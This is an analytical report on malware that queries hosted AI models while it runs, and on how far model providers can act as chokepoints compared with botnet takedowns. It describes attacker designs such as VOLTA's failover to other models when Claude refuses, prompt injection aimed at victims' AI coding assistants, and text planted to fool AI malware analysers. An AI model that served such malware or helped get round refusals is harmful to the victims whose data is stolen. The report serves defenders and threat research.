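# Malware that runs on hosted AI models: what providers can do, and what botnet takedowns teach

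## How malware, hosted models and takedowns work

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on, such as by stealing documents, encrypting files for ransom or sending spam. Some recent malware also sends requests to a commercial AI model while it runs and acts on the text that comes back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first case Google had seen in live operations, PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian government-backed group used against Ukraine.

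Every request to such a model passes through the servers of the company that runs it, which is not the attacker. That company can search its own records, close accounts and pass evidence to the police. Police forces and security companies have been doing something comparable to botnets since at least 2008, by cutting infected computers off from the people who control them. Their record can suggest what a model provider might achieve, but how far the comparison holds depends on how botnets and malware that uses hosted models work.

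### Command and control

An attacker who has broken into a computer usually needs a way to keep using it. *Command & Control* (Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja, 2014) describes a step in which the infected machine contacts the attacker, fetches further instructions and sends back whatever it has collected. The channel for this traffic is called command and control, or C2. Because the infected machine makes the first contact, the malware has to contain a way to find its controller, which an analyst can often recover by taking the program apart.

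A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator or group controls through command and control (C2). Operators use botnets to steal data, commit fraud, send spam and knock websites offline with floods of traffic. Some also rent out access to other criminals (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *Marked for Disruption*).

In the simplest design, every infected machine contacts the same few servers. This is easy to run, but *XG-BoT* (2022), a paper on detecting botnets, points out that it has a single point of failure. If the servers are shut down, the machines stay infected but receive no instructions. In November 2008, two companies cut the internet connection of McColo, a Californian hosting firm where customers ran C2 servers. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reports that industry observers measured falls of 50% to 75% in the world's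 spam, though the spammers rebuilt their networks within a few weeks.

Operators have since made their botnets harder to cut off. Some malware generates a constantly changing series of domain names for its servers, so blocking one name achieves little. Other botnets use a peer-to-peer design, in which infected machines pass instructions to each other without a central server. Gardiner and colleagues also describe C2 traffic hidden in the pages and images of social networks. This is probably the closest precedent for malware that calls an AI model, because in both cases a legitimate company owns the service, nobody can reasonably seize it, and the attacker's traffic looks much like everyone else's.

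### What a takedown can remove

A takedown is a coordinated action that cuts infected machines off from their controllers, with or without arrests. It can remove the infrastructure (the servers and domain names that carry command-and-control traffic), the operators, or the infections themselves, but few takedowns remove all three.

Takedowns usually target a botnet's infrastructure. Police can seize a server or get the company that hosts it to switch it off. They can also redirect the connections that infected machines make. Malware often looks up its command-and-control (C2) server by domain name, and defenders who gain control of that name can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole. The infected machines then connect to the sinkhole instead of the attacker's server. The attacker loses contact with them, and the defenders get a list of their network addresses, which helps in finding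 and warning the owners.

The action against Dridex, a program that steals banking credentials, reached all three targets at least in part. Ife and colleagues record that police arrested one of its operators between August and October 2015, while Britain's National Crime Agency redirected its traffic to a sinkhole. A second operation, which ran until December, combined another sinkhole with a campaign to clean infected machines. They add that operators who stay free can revive a partly dismantled botnet and make it harder to take down again.

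### The path of one request

A hosted model API lets software send text to an AI model on a provider's servers and get text back. Thousands of ordinary products work this way. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the account holder's name. Using or reselling AI model access stolen from a paying customer is called LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

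When malware makes the request, the sequence is short:

1. The malware, already running on the infected machine, puts together a piece of text that describes what it needs, and attaches an API key.
2. It sends both over an encrypted connection to the provider.
3. The provider's servers check the key, run the model on the text, charge the account and return the output.
4. The malware takes the returned text, which may be a command, a script or a choice between options, and acts on it on the victim's machine.

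Malware that uses a model API usually has to send the data it steals somewhere else. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, sends the files it collects to a separate server that the attackers control. So a model API can take over the part of command and control (C2) that decides what the malware does next, while an older kind of channel still carries the stolen data.

Sometimes a request reaches the model provider through an aggregator, a company that resells access to many providers' models through one interface. Hugging Face, which PROMPTSTEAL called, offers models from multiple partners through a single API, and the partner's machines may do the computing. The aggregator then knows who the customer is, but the partner may know only that the request came from the aggregator.

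After malware has used a hosted model, the provider normally has an account with whatever name and email address the customer gave, and some record of payment. It also has the time of each request and the network address it came from. That address often belongs to the victim, because the malware calls the model from the victim's machine, so it is more useful for identifying who was infected than who was responsible. If the attacker routes the calls through a relay, the address may not even identify the victim.

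The text of the requests is the most useful record, but it is also the least certain to survive. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for all API use by default, and these may include prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. It keeps them for up to 30 days, with exceptions such as a legal duty to retain them longer. Qualifying organisations can opt for zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* page states that the company does not store request bodies or responses when it routes requests to partners, and that its debugging logs, kept for up to 30 days, contain no user data or tokens. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that passes requests on to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not keep the inputs or outputs of batch jobs sent to those two, but its policy for batch jobs allows it to keep rule-breaking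 content for up to a year for law enforcement. A provider that first learns of a piece of malware six weeks after its last request may therefore still have the account and billing history but not the prompts or responses.

However long a provider keeps its logs, they do not record what happened on the victim's machine. The provider cannot tell from them whether the malware ran the returned command, whether the command worked, what it found or where the results went. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) deals with a partial exception, malware that submits stolen documents to an outside model for analysis, which gives the provider some of the victim's data. Even then, the provider sees only what the malware sent and has to guess at the rest.

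### Written with AI, or dependent on it

Much of what people call AI malware doesn't use a model when it runs. An attacker may use a chatbot to write or improve the program, but the finished program works without one. Closing the attacker's account might slow the next version but doesn't affect copies already in circulation. Other malware has runtime dependence, meaning that it needs an answer from a model while it runs. A model provider has something to interrupt during an attack only if the malware has this dependence. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro make a similar distinction in *LABScon25 Replay*, separating AI-themed lures from malware that has a language model as a core working part.

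Malware that calls an AI model while running appears to be a small share of all malware. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers, and Unit 42 does not describe any of them as calling a model while running. The largest group among the 12 was FunkSec, ransomware that analysts believe its makers wrote partly with a language model. Others posed as AI products or arrived alongside AI-themed lures. These figures cover only one company's customers, and the data stop in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTSTEAL. New examples have appeared since, including malware that can fall back on the victim's OpenAI key, as Mascellino reported in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (2026).

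Malware that needs a model doesn't always need a provider, because it can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Self-hosting means running such a model on machines one controls. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* contrasts two programs on this point. PromptLock, a proof of concept, runs an open-weight model from OpenAI locally, so OpenAI has no request to log and no key to revoke. LAMEHUG, also called PROMPTSTEAL, uses an open model developed by Alibaba but reaches it through Hugging Face. Hugging Face therefore has some power over the attack because it operates the service, while Alibaba has none.

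### Is the provider a chokepoint?

A chokepoint is a service that an attack must pass through and whose owner can observe or stop the attack. The difficulty is in establishing that the attack must pass through it. Clayton and colleagues reviewed years of research that found criminals clustered on some bank, registrar or hosting company and proposed intervening there. They suggest checking four things before expecting much from such an intervention: whether the cluster is real or a product of how someone measured it, whether there is a structural reason for it, how easily the criminals could switch to something else, and whether those able to intervene would actually do so.

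Pressure on concentrated services had different results in two of their examples. For pharmaceuticals advertised by spam, three banks handled 95% of the payments, and changing banks took the sellers time and money. Consistent complaints from card companies and brand owners hurt the business. But when the large registrar eNom began disabling the domains of fake pharmacies, the criminals used other registrars and moved domains that eNom had not yet disabled. Clayton and colleagues warn that criminal activity clustered around a service only because the service is cheap or convenient may scatter under pressure and become harder to track.

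A particular malware sample can depend on one provider's hosted model. Google found a hard-coded API key in PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code, and disabled the assets behind it. It is much less clear that attackers are tied to one provider. *When command and control moves into model APIs* (Neely, 2026) discusses a Windows program, analysed by security researchers at Cisco Talos, that can put the same question to models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini and act on the winning answer. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has deployed it, so it is evidence only of a design. Other attackers avoid signing up with a provider by taking over models that organisations have left exposed on the internet, as Markovic described in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

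A model provider is also in a different position from police who have seized a botnet's C2 server. That server is there for the attacker, so switching it off does little harm to anyone else. A provider can't switch off its whole service, because it has many legitimate users and the attacker is only one customer among millions. It has to find the right account first, and the attacker may be using a key stolen from an innocent company that still needs it.

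Unlike botnet defenders, a model provider does not need to redirect any traffic, because the malware's requests already come to it. It starts in roughly the position defenders reach after setting up a sinkhole, and it can refuse the next request without touching anyone else's equipment. The provider therefore has some control over something like the malware's infrastructure. The account gives it at most a lead on the operators, and it cannot clean the infected machines.

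A botnet operator who loses every C2 server can no longer tell the infected machines where to call instead. An attacker who loses an API key is equally cut off only if the malware has no other channel, and this difference may matter more than the others. If a separate C2 server is still running, the attacker can use it to send out a new key or the address of a different provider, and the malware can carry on.

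## Establishing what the malware needs from the provider

When a provider learns that malware is calling its models, it first needs to find out what the malware uses the responses for, because malware can call a model without depending on it. Unit 42 analyzed three nearly identical samples of a Windows program that steals browser cookies, system information and file listings. The program also calls OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in four places. One call requests the name of a technique for avoiding detection, which the program writes to a log file and never uses. Another requests a length of time to pause, and the program pauses for two seconds if no answer comes. None of the four calls helps the program steal anything, and Unit 42 describes the feature as "AI theater". If OpenAI closed the account, the theft would continue. Closing it might even make the program harder for defenders to spot, because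 the pointless calls make it more conspicuous.

Someone therefore has to examine the malware itself, either by reading its code or by running it on an isolated machine that can't reach the provider. The most useful things to find out are whether the malware has a default behavior when it gets no answer from the model, whether it can switch to another model, whether the attacker can send it a new key, and whether it calls the model before or after it does the damage.

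The malware and its author may also differ in how much they need the model. An installed copy can be useless without one, even though its author could replace what the model does with a few lines of ordinary code.

### Commands and code from a model

PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest case of a program that can't do its job without a model. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it under the name LAMEHUG, and Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes it to the Russian group APT28. The program poses as an image generator and guides the user through making a picture while, in the background, it asks a model at Hugging Face for Windows commands. One set of commands collects information about the computer and its network, and another copies documents from the user's folders into one place. The program runs the commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers.

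The program does not contain these commands, so a copy that can't reach the model has nothing to run. Hugging Face therefore has about as much control over an installed copy as a provider could hope for, but much less over APT28. Malware authors have long written commands for these routine tasks into their programs themselves, and Google found newer samples with extra obfuscation and a different command-and-control (C2) method, so someone was still working on the code. Losing the model would probably only force the group to write one new version. A copy also needs the model only until it has its commands, so revoking the key the next day does nothing for a victim whose documents have already been stolen.

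HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw in September 2025 and described in February 2026, uses Gemini for a different step. It is a downloader, a small program that fetches and starts other malware, but it lacks the code that does the fetching. It requests that code from Gemini, compiles it in memory and runs it. The new code then downloads the final program, which the attacker sometimes hosted on the chat service Discord. This leaves little on the disk for antivirus software to examine. Google also has little reason to object to the request, which describes an ordinary programming task and would look harmless to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

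If Gemini doesn't respond, the final program never arrives. But as with PROMPTSTEAL, other downloaders already include the part Gemini supplies. Google suspects that one person or a small group was testing the idea, partly because a single user had uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products.

PROMPTFLUX depends less on its model. It poses as an installer and uses Gemini only to rewrite its code, so that antivirus software that recognises the old version won't recognise the new one. One variant requests a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which doesn't require Gemini. A copy that lost access to Gemini would keep running, but its code would stop changing, and antivirus companies could then identify it in the usual way. However, Google's researchers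 found unfinished features that the author had switched off, including a self-rewriting function, and saw no sign that the malware could compromise a victim's device or network.

### Models that choose the next action

Other programs already contain the code they need and use a model to decide what to do with it. PROMPTSPY, first identified by the security company ESET, is a backdoor for Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap or swipe. Early reports described one use for this, pinning the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would keep running. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the goal given to Gemini is separate from the main instructions, and concluded that the developers probably meant the malware to handle other tasks.

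Without Gemini, PROMPTSPY loses this automatic navigation but remains a working backdoor. It can record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later, cover the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer that absorbs the victim's taps, and connect the phone to a server for remote control. The attackers can also replace the Gemini key through their own C2 channel without reinstalling anything, so revoking a key would interrupt the navigation only until they supplied another. Google's researchers take the replaceable key as evidence that the developers expected defenders to block parts of the system. Google has a more lasting remedy in Play Protect, the security scanner on most Android phones, which recognises known versions of the malware. Google has found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its store and describes no victims.

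Unit 42 examined a simpler case alongside the AI theater samples. This program installs Sliver, a security testing tool that attackers also use. It first sends OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of the computer, including the security software it has found, with a prompt asking whether installation would be safe. It installs Sliver only if the answer is yes. The call contributes very little, since malware normally makes this check with built-in lists of things to avoid, and an author could easily go back to one. But copies already in circulation depend on the call, so a provider that refused to answer would presumably prevent them from installing Sliver.

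#### CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM gives models the most control of any of these programs, and Neely used it to argue that command and control is moving into model APIs. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as the first publicly documented Windows malware to let a panel of commercial models make its tactical decisions. The malware is meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Cisco Talos, where Fetterman works, found it through a project that looks for malware with AI components and published the analysis on 22 September 2026.

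CLOSEDQUORUM queries up to four models in turn and carries out the action with the most votes, instead of taking orders from an attacker-run server. If the vote is tied, it follows DeepSeek's choice. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) lists the options as stealing data, hiding malicious code inside another program, making sure the malware survives a restart, and moving on, although the sample had no code for that last option.

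Suppose that DeepSeek and Mistral vote to steal data, while Qwen and Gemini vote to survive a restart. DeepSeek breaks the tie, so the malware steals data. If Google had already closed the Gemini account, the malware would still have stolen data, by two votes to one. A provider acting alone might change the result of a close vote, but the other three models would keep the malware running. Fetterman points out that having four providers also protects the malware against a model that refuses or doesn't respond. It stops acting only when all four fail, and then it sleeps and tries again.

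None of the four companies is a chokepoint alone, but together they would be a strong one. Cutting off the malware would take an American company, a French one and two Chinese ones, and all four would have to keep the accounts closed because the malware keeps trying. But CLOSEDQUORUM lacks the feature that makes PROMPTSPY so resilient, an attacker-run server that can send out replacement API keys. The developer compiles the keys into CLOSEDQUORUM's development builds. From the published description, a copy whose keys had all stopped working would have no obvious way to get new ones. It would stay on the machine and do nothing, much like a computer in a simple botnet after its only C2 server has gone.

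The publicly circulating build, however, has placeholders instead of API keys and a dummy webhook (an address to which software posts messages automatically). It can't reach any model, so no provider would find requests from it. Talos has not confirmed any deployment and never saw the whole system run. It linked the developer to criminal forum posts, going back to 2025, about carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. Those posts make it less likely that the malware was a harmless research exercise, but they don't show that it works.

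### Appraising stolen data

*Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, an infostealer that calls a model only after it has finished stealing. Infostealers are malware that collects as many passwords and account details as possible in a short time. VOLTA takes browser passwords, payment cards, recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets, access keys for cloud providers, and logged-in sessions for services such as Discord and Telegram. It then uses some of those sessions to learn more about the victim, for example by searching their Gmail for receipts that confirm a home address and retrieving their food delivery history.

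VOLTA puts all this into one file, sends it to a model and requests a written assessment that ranks the victim's valuables by how profitable they would be and judges how careful the victim is about security. An infostealer's operator can easily collect more data than anyone has time to read, and Fetterman compares the model to an intelligence analyst who sorts through it.

The file goes to OpenRouter, a model aggregator, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the first choice of model. VOLTA checks the reply for signs of a refusal. If it finds any, it sends the request to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and then if necessary to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fetterman infers that the developer expected refusals and engineered a way round them. This failover greatly reduces what Anthropic can achieve alone, because even if Claude refused every request, the operator could still get the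 assessment from one of the other models.

OpenRouter is better placed to stop VOLTA's appraisals than the companies whose models it resells, because the requests to all three models pass through it. If the requests all come from one OpenRouter account, as seems likely, closing that account would end the appraisals, whichever model was next in line.

Even OpenRouter could remove only the AI layer, the least necessary part of the attack. Fetterman calls this layer optional, and Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* also notes that VOLTA can skip it. By the time the request reaches OpenRouter, the attacker already has the passwords or is about to get them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Infostealer VOLTA lässt Claude Beute bewerten* that the results go to a customer's Telegram inbox, so the developer probably sells VOLTA or its output to other criminals.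 Without the AI assessment, those customers would have the inconvenience of sorting the data themselves. Telegram, which delivers the results, may be able to do more to disrupt the business than any AI company.

VOLTA also fits the botnet comparison badly. Like CLOSEDQUORUM, it has no attacker-run server, but it deletes itself when it finishes, so it leaves no set of infected machines to cut off. Closing an account affects only future victims, and only until the developer puts a new key into the next build. The provider does receive an unusually full description of each victim, including their employer and home address. If the request text survives, someone could use it to warn the victim.

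The Hacker News' *RatHat Android Malware Console Uses Gemini to Identify Higher-Value Victims* (2026) reports that the security company Cleafy has traced nearly 100 deployments of the RatHat console since April 2026. Criminals use the console to build Android malware and to rank victims with Gemini. Since the console is on the attackers' side, the requests presumably come from their servers and not from victims' phones. Google could not disable the malware on the phones by cutting off access to Gemini, but the network addresses in its logs might help trace the criminals, which is rarely possible when the malware itself calls the model.

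### The victim's own AI tools

QUIETVAULT doesn't bring its own API key. Google's November 2025 report describes it as a program that steals access tokens for GitHub and npm, two services that programmers use to store and share code. It then looks for AI command-line tools that the victim has already installed and uses them to search the computer for other secrets. It uploads everything to a public GitHub page that it creates. Google lists it as malware that attackers have used in real operations. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* connects it with malicious versions of Nx, a widely used package that programmers download through npm.

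The provider in this case is whichever company makes the victim's AI tool, and the account belongs to the victim, so there is no attacker's account to close. The provider could make its model refuse to search for passwords, but developers have good reasons to look for secrets left in their own code. It could suspend the account, but that would punish the victim. NIK C2 raises the same problem because it can fall back on victims' OpenAI keys.

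QUIETVAULT would also work almost as well without the AI tools. It steals the GitHub and npm tokens by conventional means, and those tokens may let the attacker tamper with software that many other people install. GitHub can do more to stop this attack than any model provider, because the attacker needs GitHub to receive the stolen data.

### An AI service as a mailbox

Malware can depend on an AI company without using AI. While investigating a break-in in July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team found a backdoor, SesameOp, that received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. The attackers had been inside the network for several months, apparently for espionage. Developers use the Assistants API to build AI agents, but it also stores messages, and the attackers used only the storage. They left an encrypted command in an OpenAI account. The backdoor collected the command, decrypted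 it, ran it on the victim's machine and left the encrypted result in the same account. OpenAI and Microsoft investigated together and confirmed that the account had not used any of OpenAI's models.

This is ordinary command and control on an unusual service, much like that of older botnets that hid their traffic in social networks. Any online service that stores text could have served the same purpose. OpenAI's advantage was presumably that many organisations expect their computers to connect to it.

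Closing the account would cut the attackers' contact with the backdoor in both directions on every machine that shared the key. It would not remove the other malicious programs that the attackers had placed around the network to run incoming commands, and the attackers could use those again if they found another way to reach them. SesameOp also created an entry in the account for each infected computer, under that computer's name, so OpenAI could have had something like the list of infected machines that defenders get from a sinkhole.

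OpenAI had scheduled the Assistants API, which SesameOp used, for retirement in August 2026 for reasons unrelated to security. The attackers would have had to rewrite the backdoor in any case.

### How strong the chokepoint is in each case

The table gives the main facts about the eight programs in the order of the role that the provider's service plays.

| Malware | Reported by | Provider called | Whose key | Use against victims | What still works without the provider |
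|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | CERT-UA; Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Hugging Face | Probably stolen | Confirmed, in Ukraine | Almost nothing, as it has no commands to run |
| HONESTCUE | Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Google | Owner not stated | Not confirmed; probably a test | It starts, but can't fetch the final malware |
| PROMPTFLUX | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Google | Built in; owner not stated | None; experimental | Everything except rewriting its own code |
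| PROMPTSPY | ESET; Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Google | Built in, but the attacker can replace it; owner not stated | Not confirmed | Remote control, PIN theft and resistance to removal |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Fetterman, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google | Placeholders in the public build | Not confirmed | With all four gone, it sleeps and retries |
| VOLTA | Fetterman, October 2026 | OpenRouter, for models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Google | Unclear | Unclear; sample first seen on 11 October 2026 | All of the theft |
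| QUIETVAULT | Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025 | Whichever one the victim uses | The victim's | Confirmed | Theft of GitHub and npm tokens |
| SesameOp | Microsoft, after finding it in July 2025 | OpenAI | An account that the attacker is thought to have used | Confirmed | No new commands arrive |

How much a provider can disrupt malware by cutting off its access to a model depends on whether the malware can work without the model's answers, much more than on how complex its requests are. PROMPTSTEAL makes only a couple of simple requests but fails without the answers, while VOLTA requests sophisticated analysis that it can work well without.

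Among programs that get commands or code from a model, the chokepoint is strong for PROMPTSTEAL and HONESTCUE, because each calls one provider and has no substitute for the answer. It is weak for PROMPTFLUX, which uses the model only to avoid detection. In all three cases it is stronger against the installed copies than against the malware's developers. Clayton and colleagues suggested asking how easily criminals could switch to something else, and here they could write the missing code themselves. A group like APT28 can certainly do that. A beginner who relied on the model because they couldn't program might find it harder, but none of these cases shows whether that is so.

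Programs that use models to choose their actions vary more in how easily a provider can stop them, depending on how they are built. Google has little control over PROMPTSPY because the attackers can send it a new key through their own channel. CLOSEDQUORUM would be vulnerable to four providers acting together but fairly safe from any one of them. When malware uses a model to appraise stolen data, cutting off access is a weak defense at best, because the theft has already happened. It is weaker still against QUIETVAULT, because the provider has no attacker's account to act on.

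Of these cases, SesameOp best fits the comparison with botnets. The malware used OpenAI's service as its command-and-control channel, and closing the account had the same effect as seizing a server. But SesameOp's attackers also had the least reason to stay with an AI company, because they weren't using the AI.

### A new phase or a set of experiments

Security researchers disagree about how much this malware matters. In a November 2025 report, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which malware changes its behaviour while it runs. Fetterman makes a broader argument in the analysis of CLOSEDQUORUM. Until now, AI has mostly made human attackers faster and let them attack more targets, but someone still had to direct each attack. A program that makes its own tactical decisions removes that person from a whole phase of the operation, so the attacker's working hours and attention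 no longer limit how much the program can do. Fetterman also notes that the attacker becomes dependent on commercial APIs, which can refuse requests, limit their number or return unusable answers.

Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, argues that announcements of AI malware have outpaced the evidence. It grades cases on a five-level scale. At level one, people experiment with AI, and at level two they use it to help with familiar tasks. At level three, malware has a model built into the attack. At level four, attack systems are designed around AI with a human still involved, and at level five, whole campaigns run without human oversight. Recorded Future puts PROMPTFLUX at level one, and PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT at level three. It found one case at level four, which other researchers dispute, and none at level five. It also counted four reports between July and November 2025 that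 claimed a first for AI malware, and notes that many of the claims looked academic, experimental or underwhelming once others examined them.

In February 2026, Google's researchers wrote that experimental AI techniques had not produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts", though they expected more testing. By May, they were presenting PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards attacks directed by models.

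Google and Recorded Future are partly answering different questions. One or two real operations are enough to support Google's claim that a new phase had begun, and PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT are real. Recorded Future asks how typical and how advanced such cases are, and its argument on that question is the stronger one for 2025, but its list of cases ends that year. VOLTA is some evidence against the idea that these are all experiments, because Fetterman considers it mature malware and it appears to have paying customers, although the mature part is the stealing, not the AI. CLOSEDQUORUM would rank high on Recorded Future's scale for its design, but at the bottom for its confirmed use.

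The sceptical view implies that providers so far have the most power over the malware that has done the least harm, with PROMPTSTEAL as an important exception. Attackers have definitely used three of the eight programs against victims, and of those only PROMPTSTEAL fails without a model's answers. CLOSEDQUORUM and HONESTCUE would also fail without their models, but nobody has confirmed their use in an attack. Providers could gain power over more harmful malware if criminals adopt designs like CLOSEDQUORUM's, but criminals may equally learn from PROMPTSPY and VOLTA, whose developers planned for interruptions from the start.

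Google's more recent reports give more attention to AI that attackers run for themselves. The September 2026 report also discusses malware that interferes with AI. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one example, DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer that tampers with the AI coding assistants in a victim's workspace and uses prompt injection (text designed to make an AI model follow an attacker's instructions) to avoid detection. Subverting the victim's AI is different from needing a model's answer in order to run.

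In the case from the headline, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. According to CyberInsider, the agents followed written instructions, scanned for weaknesses, corrected their own errors and changed network addresses without constant human help. They collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. Google said that it had still not seen attackers run a fully autonomous system that finds and exploits unknown flaws in real targets. In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group again described attackers moving beyond basic prompting to autonomous systems with several agents.

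If such agents use a hosted model, the provider could have much more power to stop them than it has with VOLTA or PROMPTSPY. The model carries out most of the operation, which stops if the provider stops answering the agent's requests. But the criminal in the September report built the system and carried out the theft in less than six hours, so a provider that took a day to notice the requests would have been too late to prevent any of it.

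## Finding the malicious calls

A provider can't close an account until it knows which one the malware is using. It may hear from an outsider who found an API key or a prompt in a malware sample, or it may notice odd traffic without having seen the malware. As far as published reports show, PROMPTSTEAL, HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY, CLOSEDQUORUM, VOLTA and SesameOp were all discovered because somebody found the malware or the break-in, not because a provider's monitoring raised an alert. These reports probably make outside research look more effective than it is, because nothing is published when a provider quietly closes a suspicious account.

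### Keys and prompts inside the malware

Malware that calls a hosted model usually contains the provider's address, an API key and a prompt, just as botnet malware contains a way to find its controller. The key and the prompt are fairly easy to search for, because providers' keys have recognisable formats and a prompt is ordinary language in the middle of a program.

In 2025, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, reported on a search of this kind. Their team wrote YARA rules (patterns for searching large collections of files) that matched the key formats of the main AI providers. A year-long search of VirusTotal produced over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys.

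Most of those files were not malware. Security Affairs describes them as mainly harmless leaks, which usually happen when a developer leaves a key in an ordinary program. To narrow the search, according to Cyber Security News, the researchers concentrated on files with several keys, because malware may carry spares, and used a language model to score how malicious the prompts in the files looked.

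This led them to MalTerminal, a Windows program they found alongside related Python scripts. Its operator chooses between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine's command line, and MalTerminal then requests the code from OpenAI's GPT-4. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* reports that the program used a since-deprecated OpenAI endpoint, which suggests that it dates from before November 2023. If so, it is the earliest known malware with a language model built in. But The Hacker News (2025) notes that there is no evidence that anyone has used it in an attack, and that it could be a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security testing.

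MalTerminal is good evidence that searching for keys and prompts can find unknown malware, but the discovery can come late. The researchers presented it in September 2025, nearly two years after it was probably written.

Providers may be running similar searches. Fishbein, in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, describes another search of VirusTotal, which found 647 different keys. Only three still worked, all from recent uploads. Fishbein takes this as a strong sign that AI companies scan VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke any they find. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, and some of the keys had probably expired or been replaced by their owners.

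If providers do run such scans, they can disable some malware before any researcher has looked at it. But if they only revoke the keys, they treat careless developers and malware authors alike. To learn about the attacker, someone also has to examine the file and the account.

### Sorting the samples

Searches like these produce far more files than analysts can read. Arctic Wolf Labs, the research team of another security company, counted over 22,000 distinct files that matched its AI-related rules between February 2025 and February 2026. The rules covered AI-written code as well as programs that call a model, so only some of the files would concern a provider.

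Cisco Talos built CAIRN, the Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network, to sort through this material. According to *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026), it works from metadata about each file, such as the text strings in it, its behaviour in an earlier test run and the labels antivirus products have given it. Analysts don't need to download or run the malware.

CAIRN first collects candidates with up to 24 filters. One looks for the internet addresses of AI providers, and another for Python programs that use common AI libraries. A third looks for text addressed to AI systems that analyse malware, which an attacker may include to make them classify the file as harmless. A fourth looks for signs that a program runs a model locally, in which case there may be no provider to contact.

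It then sorts the candidates into three tiers:

- Tier 1 means only that the file contains something related to AI, such as a provider's address.
- Tier 2 means that it contains a combination of features suggesting that the program uses AI for an attack, such as AI-related strings alongside a known command-and-control (C2) method.
- Tier 3 means that it matches the confirmed fingerprint of a named malware family.

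Almost any program that uses OpenAI's models contains OpenAI's address, so a tier 1 match gives a provider almost no information about the account behind it. A tier 2 match is a reason for an analyst to open the file. Only a tier 3 match, or a tier 2 match that an analyst has confirmed, seems a reasonable basis for acting against a customer.

CAIRN also links samples in a graph when they share a feature, such as an uploader, a domain name or an AI provider. One confirmed sample can therefore lead to others, perhaps with different keys. Markovic (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* that Talos has applied CAIRN to malware going back to July 2025. The first result Talos published was CLOSEDQUORUM, whose public build has no real keys, so even when a hunt finds malware, the provider may have no account to look up.

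Searches of VirusTotal can find only what people choose to upload. Many of the samples in Unit 42's collection were demonstrations, including ransomware whose payment address could never yield any money. Others came from companies testing their own defences, often by uploading the same file repeatedly during office hours. Outside hunters are therefore likely to find many experiments, while a program used against a few chosen victims may reach VirusTotal late or never.

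Traffic can mislead them too. Researchers at Akamai, a cloud and security company, examined a malicious file that they expected to be another program that gets code from a model, but its control traffic only imitated requests to a model API. A provider can detect this better than anyone else because it can check whether it received the requests.

### What providers look for in their own traffic

The large AI companies describe their monitoring in general terms, presumably in part to avoid helping the people they are looking for. Google has published the most examples. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that Google disables malicious users' accounts and projects, then uses what it learns to improve Gemini and its classifiers, which automatically flag suspicious requests.

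Some of Google's cases began with the requests to Gemini. A Chinese group that Google calls UNC795 used Gemini on several days a week to fix its code and to research break-ins. Its requests set off Google's safety systems, and Gemini refused to build tools that broke Google's rules. In another case, neither the requests nor the group's activity elsewhere would have been conclusive alone, but Google could compare the two. A group called UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses, and soon afterwards Google saw it send phishing messages to all of those people.

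Google also detected, in real time, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract Gemini's reasoning in order to copy its abilities. A campaign that large gives a monitoring system many prompts to analyse. PROMPTSTEAL makes only a couple of requests from each victim's machine, so a small campaign might produce less traffic than one ordinary user.

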